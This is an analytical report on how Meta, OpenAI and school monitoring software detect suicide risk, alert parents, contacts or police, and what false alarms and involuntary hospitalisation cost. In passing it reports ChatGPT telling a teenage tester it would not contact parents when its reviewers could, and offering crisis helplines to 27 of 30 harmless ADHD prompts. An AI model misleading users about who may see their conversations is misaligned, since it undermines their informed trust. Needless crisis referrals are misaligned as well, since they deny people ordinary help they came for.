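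Meta made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). That is about 52 a day, five times the 2018 rate, but the increase does not show how much automatic detection has grown. The 2018 figure covered only posts found by software, while the 2025 figure seems to cover every Facebook or Instagram post that led to a referral, including those reported by users.

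In February 2026, Meta announced that Instagram would alert parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly tries to search for suicide or self-harm within a short period. Instagram already blocks these searches and shows helplines instead. Repeated searching is an unreliable sign of danger, because a pupil preparing a talk on suicide prevention could set off an alert, while a suicidal teenager who searched only once would not.

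Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, pointed out to Fortune (2026) that Meta was on trial in two American states at the time. He accused the company of shifting the burden to parents instead of fixing its products. The alerts cover only teenagers whose parents have signed up for supervision, and Golin argued that children need protection whether or not their parents have done so.

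Since July 2026, the same parents have received alerts about conversations with Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Meta built a separate AI system to find chats in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly, and a person reads every flagged chat before an alert goes out. If the reviewer cannot tell what the teenager meant, Meta sends the alert anyway, accepting that it will distress some parents unnecessarily.

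Meta's alerts to parents about teenagers' self-harm chats with AI include expert advice on how to raise the subject but not the teenager's exact words (Constantin, 2026, *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI*). Meta introduced the alerts in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada and planned to offer them worldwide by the end of 2026. By late October, they covered Facebook as well as Instagram and Meta AI (Scripps News, 2026, *Interactive*).

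In July, Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with its chatbot suggests that someone is about to attempt suicide. It would cover both adults and teenagers, and Meta did not say that users would have to opt in. This would extend the approach Facebook applied to posts in 2017 to conversations that people may consider private.

### How many people tell ChatGPT

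OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rate had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have such conversations.

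This estimate is uncertain because OpenAI needs software to find such rare conversations. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other users, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the estimate, unless OpenAI corrected for them. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. It also acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

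The 0.15% figure also leaves out ChatGPT users who only hint at suicidal thoughts or don't mention them. It may include some people who are writing fiction or testing the chatbot.

### Alerts about teenagers

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025, which work only if a parent and a teenager have linked their ChatGPT accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, but it may take a few hours before the system can send any, according to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

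When software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. The message briefly describes the type of concern and links to advice. The parent does not receive the conversation and cannot read the teenager's other chats. The teenager can stop the alerts at any time by unlinking their account from the parent's, but OpenAI then tells the parent that the accounts are no longer linked.

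Like Meta, OpenAI would rather send some false alarms than stay silent. When it published *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI was still working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and it could not reach a parent. The help page, which OpenAI updated in October 2026, tells parents to call emergency services themselves if they think their child is in danger.

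OpenAI has since widened the alerts beyond suicide and self-harm. It now also tells parents if it deactivates a linked account over violent threats, a change it announced in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI said it was adding alerts about eating disorders as part of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users it believes are under 18.

### Trusted Contact for adults

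Adults can choose for themselves who should hear from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature in May, and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a help page, gives further details. It works as follows:

1. The user nominates one adult in ChatGPT's settings and provides an email address and, preferably, a phone number.
2. The nominee receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept it. Until then, the feature is inactive.
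3. If software detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests ways to begin.
4. Trained reviewers look at the conversation. OpenAI tries to complete this within an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or ChatGPT. It says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It does not quote the conversation.

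OpenAI sends a conversation to reviewers for this purpose only if the warning in step 3 has appeared, so users have some notice before a friend or relative hears about it and can contact that person first. OpenAI's pages on parental controls describe no such warning for teenagers.

An alert sent at night may go unread for hours. Suppose Lena has nominated her sister and tells ChatGPT at 11.30 p.m. that she is thinking of ending her life. ChatGPT warns her that it may notify her sister, a reviewer confirms the concern at 12.15, and the message reaches her sister's phone, which is on silent until seven. Coppersmith and colleagues found that periods of elevated suicidal thinking usually last one to three hours, so Lena's might have passed, or she might have acted, before her sister woke up. OpenAI tells users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that they should not rely on it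 alone.

Human review also limits how many conversations the system can handle. Suppose 9 million people had a trusted contact. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 13,500 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. A classifier that caught 85% of these people and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would produce about 20,500 cases a week, or roughly two a minute. If each case took ten minutes to review, 20 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times. OpenAI describes its team as small, so either far fewer people have enrolled or the software passes on only the most alarming conversations.

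| System | Who has to opt in | What triggers it | Who reviews it | Who may hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram posts | Nobody | A worrying post, comments or live video | Meta's reviewers | The user; emergency services in serious cases |
| Instagram searches | Parents, through supervision tools | Repeated searches in a short time | Not stated | Parents |
| Meta AI chats of teenagers | Parents, through supervision tools | A chat that suggests suicide or self-harm | Meta's reviewers | Parents |
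| ChatGPT parental alerts | Parent and teenager | Signs of serious self-harm risk | OpenAI's reviewers | One parent or guardian |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | The user and the contact | Talk of suicide that raises serious concern | OpenAI's reviewers | One adult chosen by the user |

### A feature that is hard to find

Making Trusted Contact opt-in protects people's choices, but the feature does nothing for those who have never heard of it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that its reporter, an existing ChatGPT user, had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had the reporter's editor or several other users. A colleague then opened a new account and found no mention of it during sign-up. When she asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, the chatbot suggested that she might be thinking of another app.

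OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations. In typed conversations, ChatGPT may suggest setting up Trusted Contact when a user seems to be in serious distress. This is a poor time to set it up, because the contact still has to read and accept the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

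Some of the people this feature is meant for want it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, had held focus groups with people who had survived suicide attempts or struggled with suicidal thoughts. They said they would like to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside found the feature's steps simple, though perhaps harder for someone very upset.

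But these people already attended peer support groups and knew how much contact with others could help. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and that those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to name a contact. So the feature may mostly attract people who already have someone to call.

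OpenAI reported "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave NPR no numbers. It had earlier described families' engagement with parental controls as "encouraging", also without numbers. Without these figures, one cannot calculate how many users have these protections or how many alerts to expect.

### An outside test of the alerts

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns for children's safety online, tried to find out when ChatGPT alerts parents. Its Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts in total before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, on subjects from homework to mental health. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the results.

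In the most direct test, researchers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and no chat history, and linked each to a parent's account before any conversation began. Testers played four invented teenagers: one suicidal, one harming herself, and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit statements about the crisis, but no alerts arrived.

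Alerts did arrive in a separate, longer set of tests. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these called for a crisis resource such as a helpline. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first serious statement and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another such account, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived again, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, both within an hour of testing on those subjects.

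These figures are not success rates of 2 in 990 and 2 in 450, because many of the prompts covered conditions for which OpenAI does not promise alerts, such as psychosis and mania. All the prompts in each test also came from a single account, and a sensible system would not send a parent hundreds of messages about the same child. The three-day delay before the first alert is more informative, and it is far too slow for a crisis. But the alerts did not include the time of the worrying conversation, so parents and testers could not tell which message had triggered them.

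The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a particular statement is. A teenager who had used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentioned suicide for the first time might not trigger an alert.

OpenAI offered the institute another explanation, that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before it can send alerts. It later added a similar warning to its help page. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), a company spokesperson said the testers had not waited long enough. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours, but its director, Tom Siegel, told NPR that several of those linked for longer had still produced no alerts.

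The institute did not say how many accounts had been linked for long enough, so it is unclear how much this weakens the test. If ChatGPT sent alerts in 22% of such conversations, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no alerts from 12 independent accounts. With only six usable accounts, the chance would be about the same even if the alert rate were 39%. The uncertainty is wider still because testers reused the same four characters, so the accounts weren't fully independent. The test is therefore good evidence that alerts are unreliable in new accounts, but it cannot show that they never work.

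OpenAI announced the eating disorder alerts on 18 August but did not switch them on until 10 September. The institute's tests after the launch ran from 25 August to 28 September. If testers held some of the conversations about eating disorders before 10 September, those conversations could not have triggered an alert, however long the accounts had been linked. That would not explain why the accounts of the two characters who talked about suicide and self-harm produced no alerts.

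Explanations other than the institute's are also possible. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations behind them, but they were also paid accounts and had presumably been linked for much longer, while the accounts that produced no alerts were free. A clearer test would link a set of free accounts a day in advance, fill half with weeks of homework questions and half with sensitive conversations, and then use the same script on all of them.

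If OpenAI is right, the gap affects only conversations in the first few hours after linking, and most teenagers will soon be past it. The institute's explanation would mean that the alerts are least reliable the first time a teenager mentions suicide, when a parent is least likely to know already.

### Gaps that do not depend on the classifier

Teenagers who register as adults may not be covered by the alert system. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, school and other teenage concerns. ChatGPT did not move any of these accounts to the teenage version, even when a tester gave an age of 13 and the chatbot repeated it back. OpenAI's age prediction might take longer than a week, but until it works, these teenagers have no link to a parent.

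A teenager may also not realize that OpenAI can contact their parents. On a linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT told a tester that it would not contact their parents. This may have been true of the chatbot itself, but OpenAI's reviewers could have contacted the parents. A teenager who learned this only after an alert might not confide in the chatbot again.

If no alert goes out, the chatbot's own reply is the only response. In the institute's tests, the share of replies about suicide or self-harm that named a crisis helpline fell from 88% before the launch to 77% after. Across all the conditions tested, the share of replies that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model during those months, so it is unclear whether the new teenage settings caused either change.

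### Why scripted tests find misses but not false alarms

In a scripted test, the tester decides in advance that an invented teenager is in danger. If no alert arrives, the system has missed a case, or at least the kind its designers say it should catch. The tester does not learn whether the classifier failed to flag the conversation or a reviewer read it and decided against an alert.

Every character in the same test is in crisis, so a system that alerted every parent would get full marks. The test therefore cannot measure how often parents receive alerts about children who are safe.

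Researchers could add harmless scripts, such as an essay about a play in which someone dies by suicide or a conversation about a friend's illness. The institute did something similar with ChatGPT's replies. Its experts judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in reply to 27 of them. The chatbot can therefore refer people needlessly, though these referrals were not alerts to parents.

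If testers ran 1,000 harmless scripts and received no alert, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 0.3%. Suppose that a million linked teenagers each had one conversation a week and that 0.15% of them, or 1,500, showed explicit signs of suicidal intent. A false alarm rate of 0.3% would produce about 3,000 mistaken alerts a week, twice the number of teenagers with such signs. The actual number of false alarms would also depend on how often teenagers write essays, lyrics and jokes about suicide, which only the company can count.

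Scripted tests may also misjudge how often the system misses cases. The testers' statements were explicit, while many teenagers hint or change the subject, so the system might miss a larger share of real cases than invented ones. But it might miss fewer if it uses information from months of ordinary conversation.

### Faster services, and figures the companies could publish

The institute has also tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, where the same kinds of explicit statements led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. These apps serve far fewer people than ChatGPT and are designed to deal with such problems, so more of their flags are probably correct and calls are more practical. Still, the tests show that a company can respond to a first statement without waiting for weeks of history.

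The mental health chatbot study described in the previous section reported how many users triggered an alert and how many of those users were reached by clinicians. Meta and OpenAI, which run larger services, have not published these figures.

Meta and OpenAI could publish the same series of figures: how many people have enrolled, how many conversations the software flags, how many alerts reviewers approve, how long each takes, and how many recipients contact the person concerned. They could also ask recipients whether the concern was justified. A parent may not know, and someone in danger may deny it, but a rough figure would be better than none. Meta could also ask emergency services what they found on welfare checks.

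Missed cases are harder to count because reviewers would have to read private conversations that the software had not flagged. Suppose a million unflagged conversations included 200 from people in danger, 100 of them among the 10,000 that scored just below the threshold. A random sample of 1,000 from the whole million would probably contain none of the 200. A random sample of 1,000 from those 10,000 would contain about ten, enough to estimate roughly how many people a slightly lower threshold would find. The other 100 would remain almost impossible to count.

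The institute asked OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert and how long one should take to arrive, to include the time of the conversation in each alert, and to give independent researchers access to data and internal test results. In October 2026, the institute noted that OpenAI had released no safety data on individual features that outsiders could use to check its launch promises. OpenAI has since begun to report more generally on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. Future reports could include the number of alerts and how many of them parents found justified.

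## Recorded harms of acting on an alert

A mistaken response can do more harm when the responder has more power over the person. A message can be unwelcome, an alert to a school can lead to punishment, and a police visit can end in an unwanted hospital admission. The fullest record of such harms comes from American schools, mostly false alarms, discipline and a few arrests. The strongest evidence about deaths comes from a study of adults in Pennsylvania, in which involuntary hospital admission nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose among patients whom some doctors would have admitted and others would have sent home. Software played no known part in those cases. Some other harms, such as those from alerting a violent parent, are plausible but rarely recorded.

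### Unwanted messages

Some people receive messages they don't need. In the Koko trial, about 18% of flagged users said the system had made a mistake. It is less clear whether a single message can seriously hurt anyone. In the largest outreach trial, patients offered an online skills course harmed themselves more often than patients in usual care. But that programme lasted up to a year and its participants were already in treatment, so the result is only indirect evidence that one message could cause similar harm.

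A message may also reach the wrong reader. Suppose Lena shares a tablet with a partner who controls whom she talks to. A notification offering help with suicidal thoughts would reveal what she had been writing about, and the partner might stop her from writing. This is a fear rather than a recorded harm. A network could easily reduce the risk by not mentioning suicidal thoughts in the notification.

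### False alarms at school

Programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert scan what students write on school accounts and devices, and alert staff to signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. Thousands of American school districts use them, according to Lurye's Associated Press (AP) investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025). Almost half of American schoolchildren are monitored for suicide or self-harm risk, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024).

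The best figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the AP obtained the school district's data through a public records request. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Homework caused over 200 of the false alarms. One student told the AP that the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". Staff called students from a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their pictures, but copies showed none. The district later changed the software's settings to reduce such errors.

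These figures don't measure how accurately Gaggle detects suicide risk. The alerts also covered violence and nudity, and school officials judged them and may have dismissed alerts about some students who were suicidal. Nobody seems to have checked how many suicidal students the software missed.

A client of Social Sentinel, a service that scanned social media for schools, estimated that 90% of its alerts were false positives, according to an investigation on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The client could name only a couple of situations in a year that the service had found first. The company's chief executive said it preferred to err on the side of caution.

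*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an AP and Seattle Times article reposted by Value the Markets, reports that Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, in a year. That was about 10% of the district's enrolment, and at one arts school the share was about one in four. A similar share of American adolescents, 10.3%, had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, but the students flagged were not necessarily the ones with such thoughts. One girl at the arts school had to see the principal over a mildly violent scene in a short story she had written. One such meeting may be a small harm, but the total harm is greater if a school holds them with a quarter of its students.

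### What alerts cost staff and students

Reviewing alerts takes staff time. Littleton Public Schools in Colorado employs one person full time to investigate them, according to EdTech Magazine's *How Digital Monitoring Became One School District's Warning System* (2025). Lawrence received about four alerts a day, counting weekends. If each took 20 minutes, staff spent roughly 400 hours on them in ten months, including about 260 on nonissues. Software companies do not always help with the sorting; only 6 of the 14 examined in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* reported having a team of people who checked the flags.

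Although the workload is documented, its consequences are mostly inferred. Counsellors who spend hours reviewing homework essays have less time for students who ask for help, and people who see many false alarms may start to skim the alerts. No district has published figures showing whether either effect has led staff to overlook a student in danger.

Discipline is documented only through individual accounts. RAND, an American research institute, interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others for *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024, first published 2023). In Time, the researchers relayed a teacher's account of a school that suspended a student with a mental health problem instead of sending them to a counsellor. They also found that many schools automatically forward suicide alerts to the police at weekends and on holidays, when no staff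 are available to check them.

The most severe case Lurye describes began with an apparent threat rather than a sign of suicide. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing people while chatting with classmates through her school account. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her family says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle has little control over how schools respond to its alerts. Its chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

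Stored alerts can also leak. When reporters from the AP and The Seattle Times requested records, they received access by mistake to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents, according to Newsday. The files had no password, so anyone with the link could have read them. It is not known whether anyone else did.

These harms probably fall more heavily on poor students. Education Week (2021) points out that poor students without their own computer may have to do more of their private writing on school devices, where the software can scan it. A richer classmate could write the same thing on their own laptop without triggering an alert.

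### Students whom staff say they saved

School staff also describe alerts that helped. Officials in Lawrence say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A superintendent told the RAND researchers that monitoring can identify at-risk students whom staff had not been worried about. A counsellor in Vancouver values even the less serious alerts, because they give her a reason to meet students she doesn't know. In Littleton, six students died by suicide in four years. When the pandemic closed classrooms, the district relied mainly on students' digital activity to find those who were struggling.

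Some of these accounts are probably true. A student may type into a search box something they would not tell an adult, and a counsellor who reads it that afternoon may be able to help. But staff cannot know what would have happened without the alert. The Lawrence count also combines suicide with violence and comes from a district that students were suing over the software.

GoGuardian (2025), which sells the monitoring tool Beacon, estimates that it has prevented physical harm to 18,623 students since March 2020. It also cites the school district of Neosho, Missouri, which once had a youth suicide rate 30 times the national average and then reported no deaths by suicide in four years.

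A fall like Neosho's may be regression to the mean, because districts tend to buy such tools after an unusually bad period. A district with 5,000 students and a normal yearly rate of 6 suicides per 100,000 would average about 1.2 deaths in four years, and would have a 30% chance of none in that time even without the software.

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared youth suicide rates in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 counties without it. Rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower in the counties that used Beacon. The difference remained after adjustment for demographic and regional factors.

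By its own account, the study offers limited grounds for concluding that Beacon caused the difference. Counties whose schools keep paying for such a tool may also employ more counsellors or take prevention more seriously. The effect is also surprisingly large. To achieve it through alerts alone, schools would have to find half of the young people who would otherwise have died and prevent 53% of the deaths among them, which matches the reduction in attempts assumed for a full course of therapy in earlier cost calculations. Beacon may have had a smaller benefit, but these data cannot separate it from the effects of other differences between the counties.

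RAND's researchers wrote that no study had followed up flagged students to check whether they were at risk, or counted the at-risk students the software missed. So it remains unclear whether, in Lawrence for example, the roughly 400 useful alerts did more good than the other 800 did harm.

### Families who are not safe to tell

Alerting a parent relies on the parent to help. For lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBTQ) students, an alert may also reveal something they had kept secret. The RAND researchers cite reports that software flags these students' searches unusually often, which can reveal their sexuality to school officials. They also cite a 2023 study in which monitoring programs consistently flagged material about race, gender and sexual orientation, including searches for the Gay Men's Chorus of Washington.

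Software has therefore been documented flagging such material, but how often this outs a student is uncertain. Jackson (2026), in *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, says that 29% to 30% of LGBTQ students in monitored schools reported that this kind of software had outed them. If the question was whether the software had outed "you or someone you know", one widely discussed case could produce dozens of positive answers, and the true share of students outed might be far below 29%, although even 1% would be serious.

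Staff could also search for such students deliberately. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, told The Pitch, in *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, that schools can customise these tools, so somebody who wanted to find every student in a particular category could do so. She was warning about what the tools allow, not reporting that a school had done this.

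Alerting an abusive parent could do more harm than outing a teenager. If a girl is suicidal because her father hits her, an alert gives him a reason to search her phone and punish her for talking. Neither Lurye nor the RAND researchers describe such a case, so this harm is undocumented. Cases would be hard to document, because a frightened child has good reason not to report the abuse and the company that sent the alert would not hear about it. Violence at home probably makes suicidal thoughts more likely, so abusive parents may be more common among families who receive alerts than among families in general.

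The design of an alert can reduce the danger. Meta and OpenAI do not quote a teenager's words to parents, so their alerts are less likely to reveal the teenager's sexuality. Adults who use OpenAI's Trusted Contact choose who receives the alert. A school counsellor can ask a student who is safe to tell before calling anyone, but an automatic message goes to whichever parent is registered.

### Police at the door

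Facebook has prompted thousands of police visits but has published nothing about how they ended. *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (The New York Times, 2018) describes a small sample of four police reports obtained by journalists.

| Place | What was happening | What Facebook's call changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rock Hill, South Carolina | A man was streaming a suicide attempt | Officers learned where he was and took him to hospital, although he tried to flee |
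| A town in Ohio | A woman had posted that she intended to kill herself when she got home | An officer found her. She denied being suicidal, but he told her she had to go to hospital, either voluntarily or in custody |
| Mashpee, Massachusetts | A man died by suicide during a live stream | Nothing. The call came 53 minutes after another police department had raised the alarm |
| Macon, Georgia | A teenager was streaming an attempt, which she survived | Nothing. Officers had already found her |

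In one of the four cases, the call clearly helped. The Ohio case is ambiguous, because people in danger often deny that they are, but it shows that a call from Facebook can lead to a hospital visit under threat of custody. Facebook told the newspaper that it did not follow up what happened after it called the police, and gave privacy as the reason. As of 2018, it had therefore apparently never collected the data needed to determine what share of the visits were justified.

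The article does not say whether software or another user first flagged each of these four people. Many welfare checks that begin with a social media post do not involve a classifier. In The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017), a Toronto woman staying in New York says that an acquaintance reported song lyrics she had posted on Facebook. Police came to her hotel room, took away her sharp objects and stayed for two hours. She was not suicidal that day. Her experience is an example of a mistaken check, but it is not evidence about the accuracy of software.

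Nobody knows how often a visit triggered by software ends in injury or death. The newspaper's descriptions of the four reports include no case of an officer hurting anyone, but even if one visit in 100 led to a serious injury, four visits would have a 96% chance of including none. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), the health law scholar Mason Marks lists violent confrontations with police, unnecessary confinement and even an increase in suicides among the risks of such systems, but he bases this on argument rather than measurement. The RAND researchers infer the danger from other mental health calls and consider it greatest for young people of colour.

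There is some evidence that Black people are more exposed to this kind of response. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, police take people to an emergency department when someone reports that they may be a danger to themselves or others. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) reports that Black residents make up 13.5% of the county's population but 28% of the patients evaluated there for involuntary hospitalisation. Doctors therefore evaluated Black residents about two and a half times as often, per person, as other residents. Differences in illness, in access to earlier care or in how readily people call the authorities could all contribute. If software leads to more of these emergency visits, the extra visits may well be distributed just as unevenly, but nobody has measured this.

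An autistic, deaf or psychotic person may not respond to instructions as a police officer expects, and the officer may mistake this for defiance. This is a reasonable fear when an online flag prompts the visit, but there are no figures on it.

People could also trigger alerts maliciously. Facebook's reviewers also act on users' reports, so a former partner could report an old message or a song lyric to send police to someone's home. At school, a classmate could type something alarming on an unlocked laptop. The New York Times and Lurye describe no such case, so their investigations don't show how common this is. But the visit in New York shows that a single report about lyrics can be enough to bring the police, whatever the motive.

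### Why patients admitted against their will fare worse

Police visits and school alerts sometimes lead to a psychiatric examination or hospital stay without the person's consent. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 cases under a state law that allows involuntary examinations, or about one for every seven alerts. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember such an examination as traumatic. The district's figures don't show how many of the 72 children were in danger, how many stayed in hospital or how they felt afterwards.

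Research on adults often finds poor outcomes after involuntary admission. *Holding the Guardrails on Involuntary Commitment* (Coleman, 2024) cites a study in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide after leaving. But doctors try to admit the patients in most danger, so those patients would probably fare worse than others even if hospital helped them.

Suppose that 1,000 people have an 8% risk of dying by suicide without hospital care, another 1,000 have a 1% risk, and a hospital stay halves either risk. Doctors admit 800 people from the first group and 200 from the second. Of the 1,000 people admitted, 33 die, compared with 24 of the 1,000 sent home. The hospital stays saved 33 lives, but the death rate is still higher among the people admitted.

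Researchers can compare patients with similar diagnoses and histories, but the records rarely contain everything the doctor noticed. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes a German study of more than 145,000 admissions that matched patients this way. Treatment on unlocked wards was associated with fewer suicide attempts than treatment on locked ones. The large sample doesn't rule out the possibility that staff put the patients who seemed most desperate on locked wards for reasons nobody recorded.

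### Comparing strict and lenient doctors

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy avoided this problem by studying evaluations in Allegheny County, where the next doctor to become free usually takes the most urgent case waiting. Which doctor a patient sees is therefore close to random among the doctors on a given shift. The doctors' admission rates vary widely, from 64% of the patients they evaluate at the fifth percentile to 93% at the 95th.

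An invented example shows how this helps. Dr Adams admits 640 of 1,000 patients, and Dr Brown admits 930 of 1,000 similar patients. Within three months, 20 of Adams's patients and 23 of Brown's have died by suicide or overdose. The patients were alike on average, so the extra deaths should be due to the extra 290 admissions:

effect of admission = (2.3% − 2.0%) / (93% − 64%) ≈ 1 percentage point

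Those 290 patients, who can't be identified individually, are the ones Brown would admit and Adams would send home. Emanuel and colleagues call such cases "judgment calls". The calculation does not apply to patients whom both doctors would admit.

The study covered 16,630 evaluations by 424 doctors at 14 hospitals between 2014 and 2023, and compared doctors only with others at the same hospital on the same shift pattern. About 43% of patients were people whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not. Among these patients, admission raised the estimated share who died by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to 2.1%. It also raised the estimated share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

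One passage of the paper can mislead readers. It links a rise of about one percentage point in deaths to being seen by a doctor who is ten percentage points more likely to admit patients. If that were right, the effect of admission itself would be about ten times as large as the study reports. The one-point figure fits a comparison between admitting a patient and sending the patient home.

The researchers also looked for reasons and found that earnings fell by $1,128 in the quarter after the evaluation, or 19% of what employed patients had been earning. Among people who had not recently used a homeless shelter, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first month. Someone who is suddenly absent for several days and cannot call their employer may lose their job and then their home. Admission did not clearly increase the use of outpatient care or prescribed medication, so patients seem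 to have suffered these harms without getting better treatment afterwards.

The method depends on assumptions that the researchers could only partly test. Patients' characteristics did not predict whether they saw a strict or a lenient doctor, which suggests that the assignment was close to random. The assumption that doctors affect deaths only through the decision to admit is a harder problem. If lenient doctors are also better at calming people or arranging help for those they send home, some of the difference would be due to that skill. This is less of a concern for admitted patients, because other doctors treat them, but it remains a concern for patients sent home.

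The researchers compared different patients whom different doctors had examined, so they did not need two opinions on anyone. Freddie deBoer's critique, *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, wrongly describes the judgment-call cases as patients about whom one doctor said yes and another said no. Critics can still fairly question whether the patients and doctors were comparable in every way that matters.

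The study counted accidental overdoses among the deaths, so it is unclear how much of the increase was suicide. Doctors in the county admit 78% of the people they evaluate. Where doctors admit fewer, the borderline patients might be more ill and benefit from hospital. The study left out repeat evaluations and everyone under 18, so it offers little evidence about the children in Polk County. In *Frequently Asked Questions* about the paper, the researchers warn against concluding that all involuntary admissions do more harm than good.

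The finding comes from another setting, so applying it to online flagging is an inference, but a worrying one. Relatives and friends, many of whom had presumably seen the person that day, referred almost half of the patients in Pennsylvania. A police officer responding to a post knows much less about the person, as does the doctor who then has to decide, so more of these cases may well be borderline.

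Emanuel and colleagues also tested whether the evaluation, including the journey to hospital with the police, does harm. County officials decide which calls justify an evaluation, and some approve 73% of them while others approve 95%. The researchers compared patients handled by stricter and more lenient officials and found no significant effect on deaths or violent crime charges, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out substantial harm.

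### Silence after a bad experience

People may stop talking honestly about suicidal thoughts if they expect the police to come, Marks told NPR, according to YR Media's *4 Reasons You Should Care About Facebook’s Suicide Prevention Tool*. In the Koko trial, not wanting the police called was a common reason for avoiding crisis services. No one has measured whether fear of an alert also stops people from writing to friends or searching for help.

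MPR News' *Facebook's suicide prevention tools connect friends, test privacy* (2015) reports that one Reddit user said he was hospitalized against his will after sharing a post about his suicidal thoughts. If other users of a forum read a story like that, it could affect far more people than the intervention itself. Suppose 1,000 suicidal people write on a forum and police visit 20 of them. If news of the visits persuades 100 others to stop writing, those 100 lose the replies that other users would have sent, and the software can no longer find them.

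The evidence from Pennsylvania is slightly reassuring. It shows no drop in outpatient visits after a forced admission, and one would expect a drop if forced admission turned many people against all mental health care. But patients may keep an appointment and still decide not to mention suicide.

### What it costs to miss someone

A school or network that does nothing can also do harm. After six deaths, staff in Littleton asked whether they could have known sooner. Such deaths weigh heavily on anyone setting an alert threshold, and they should. But failing to flag someone does harm only to the extent that a response would have helped. A missed visit does no harm if it would not have reduced the person's risk, and the person is better off without a visit that would have led to a harmful hospital admission.

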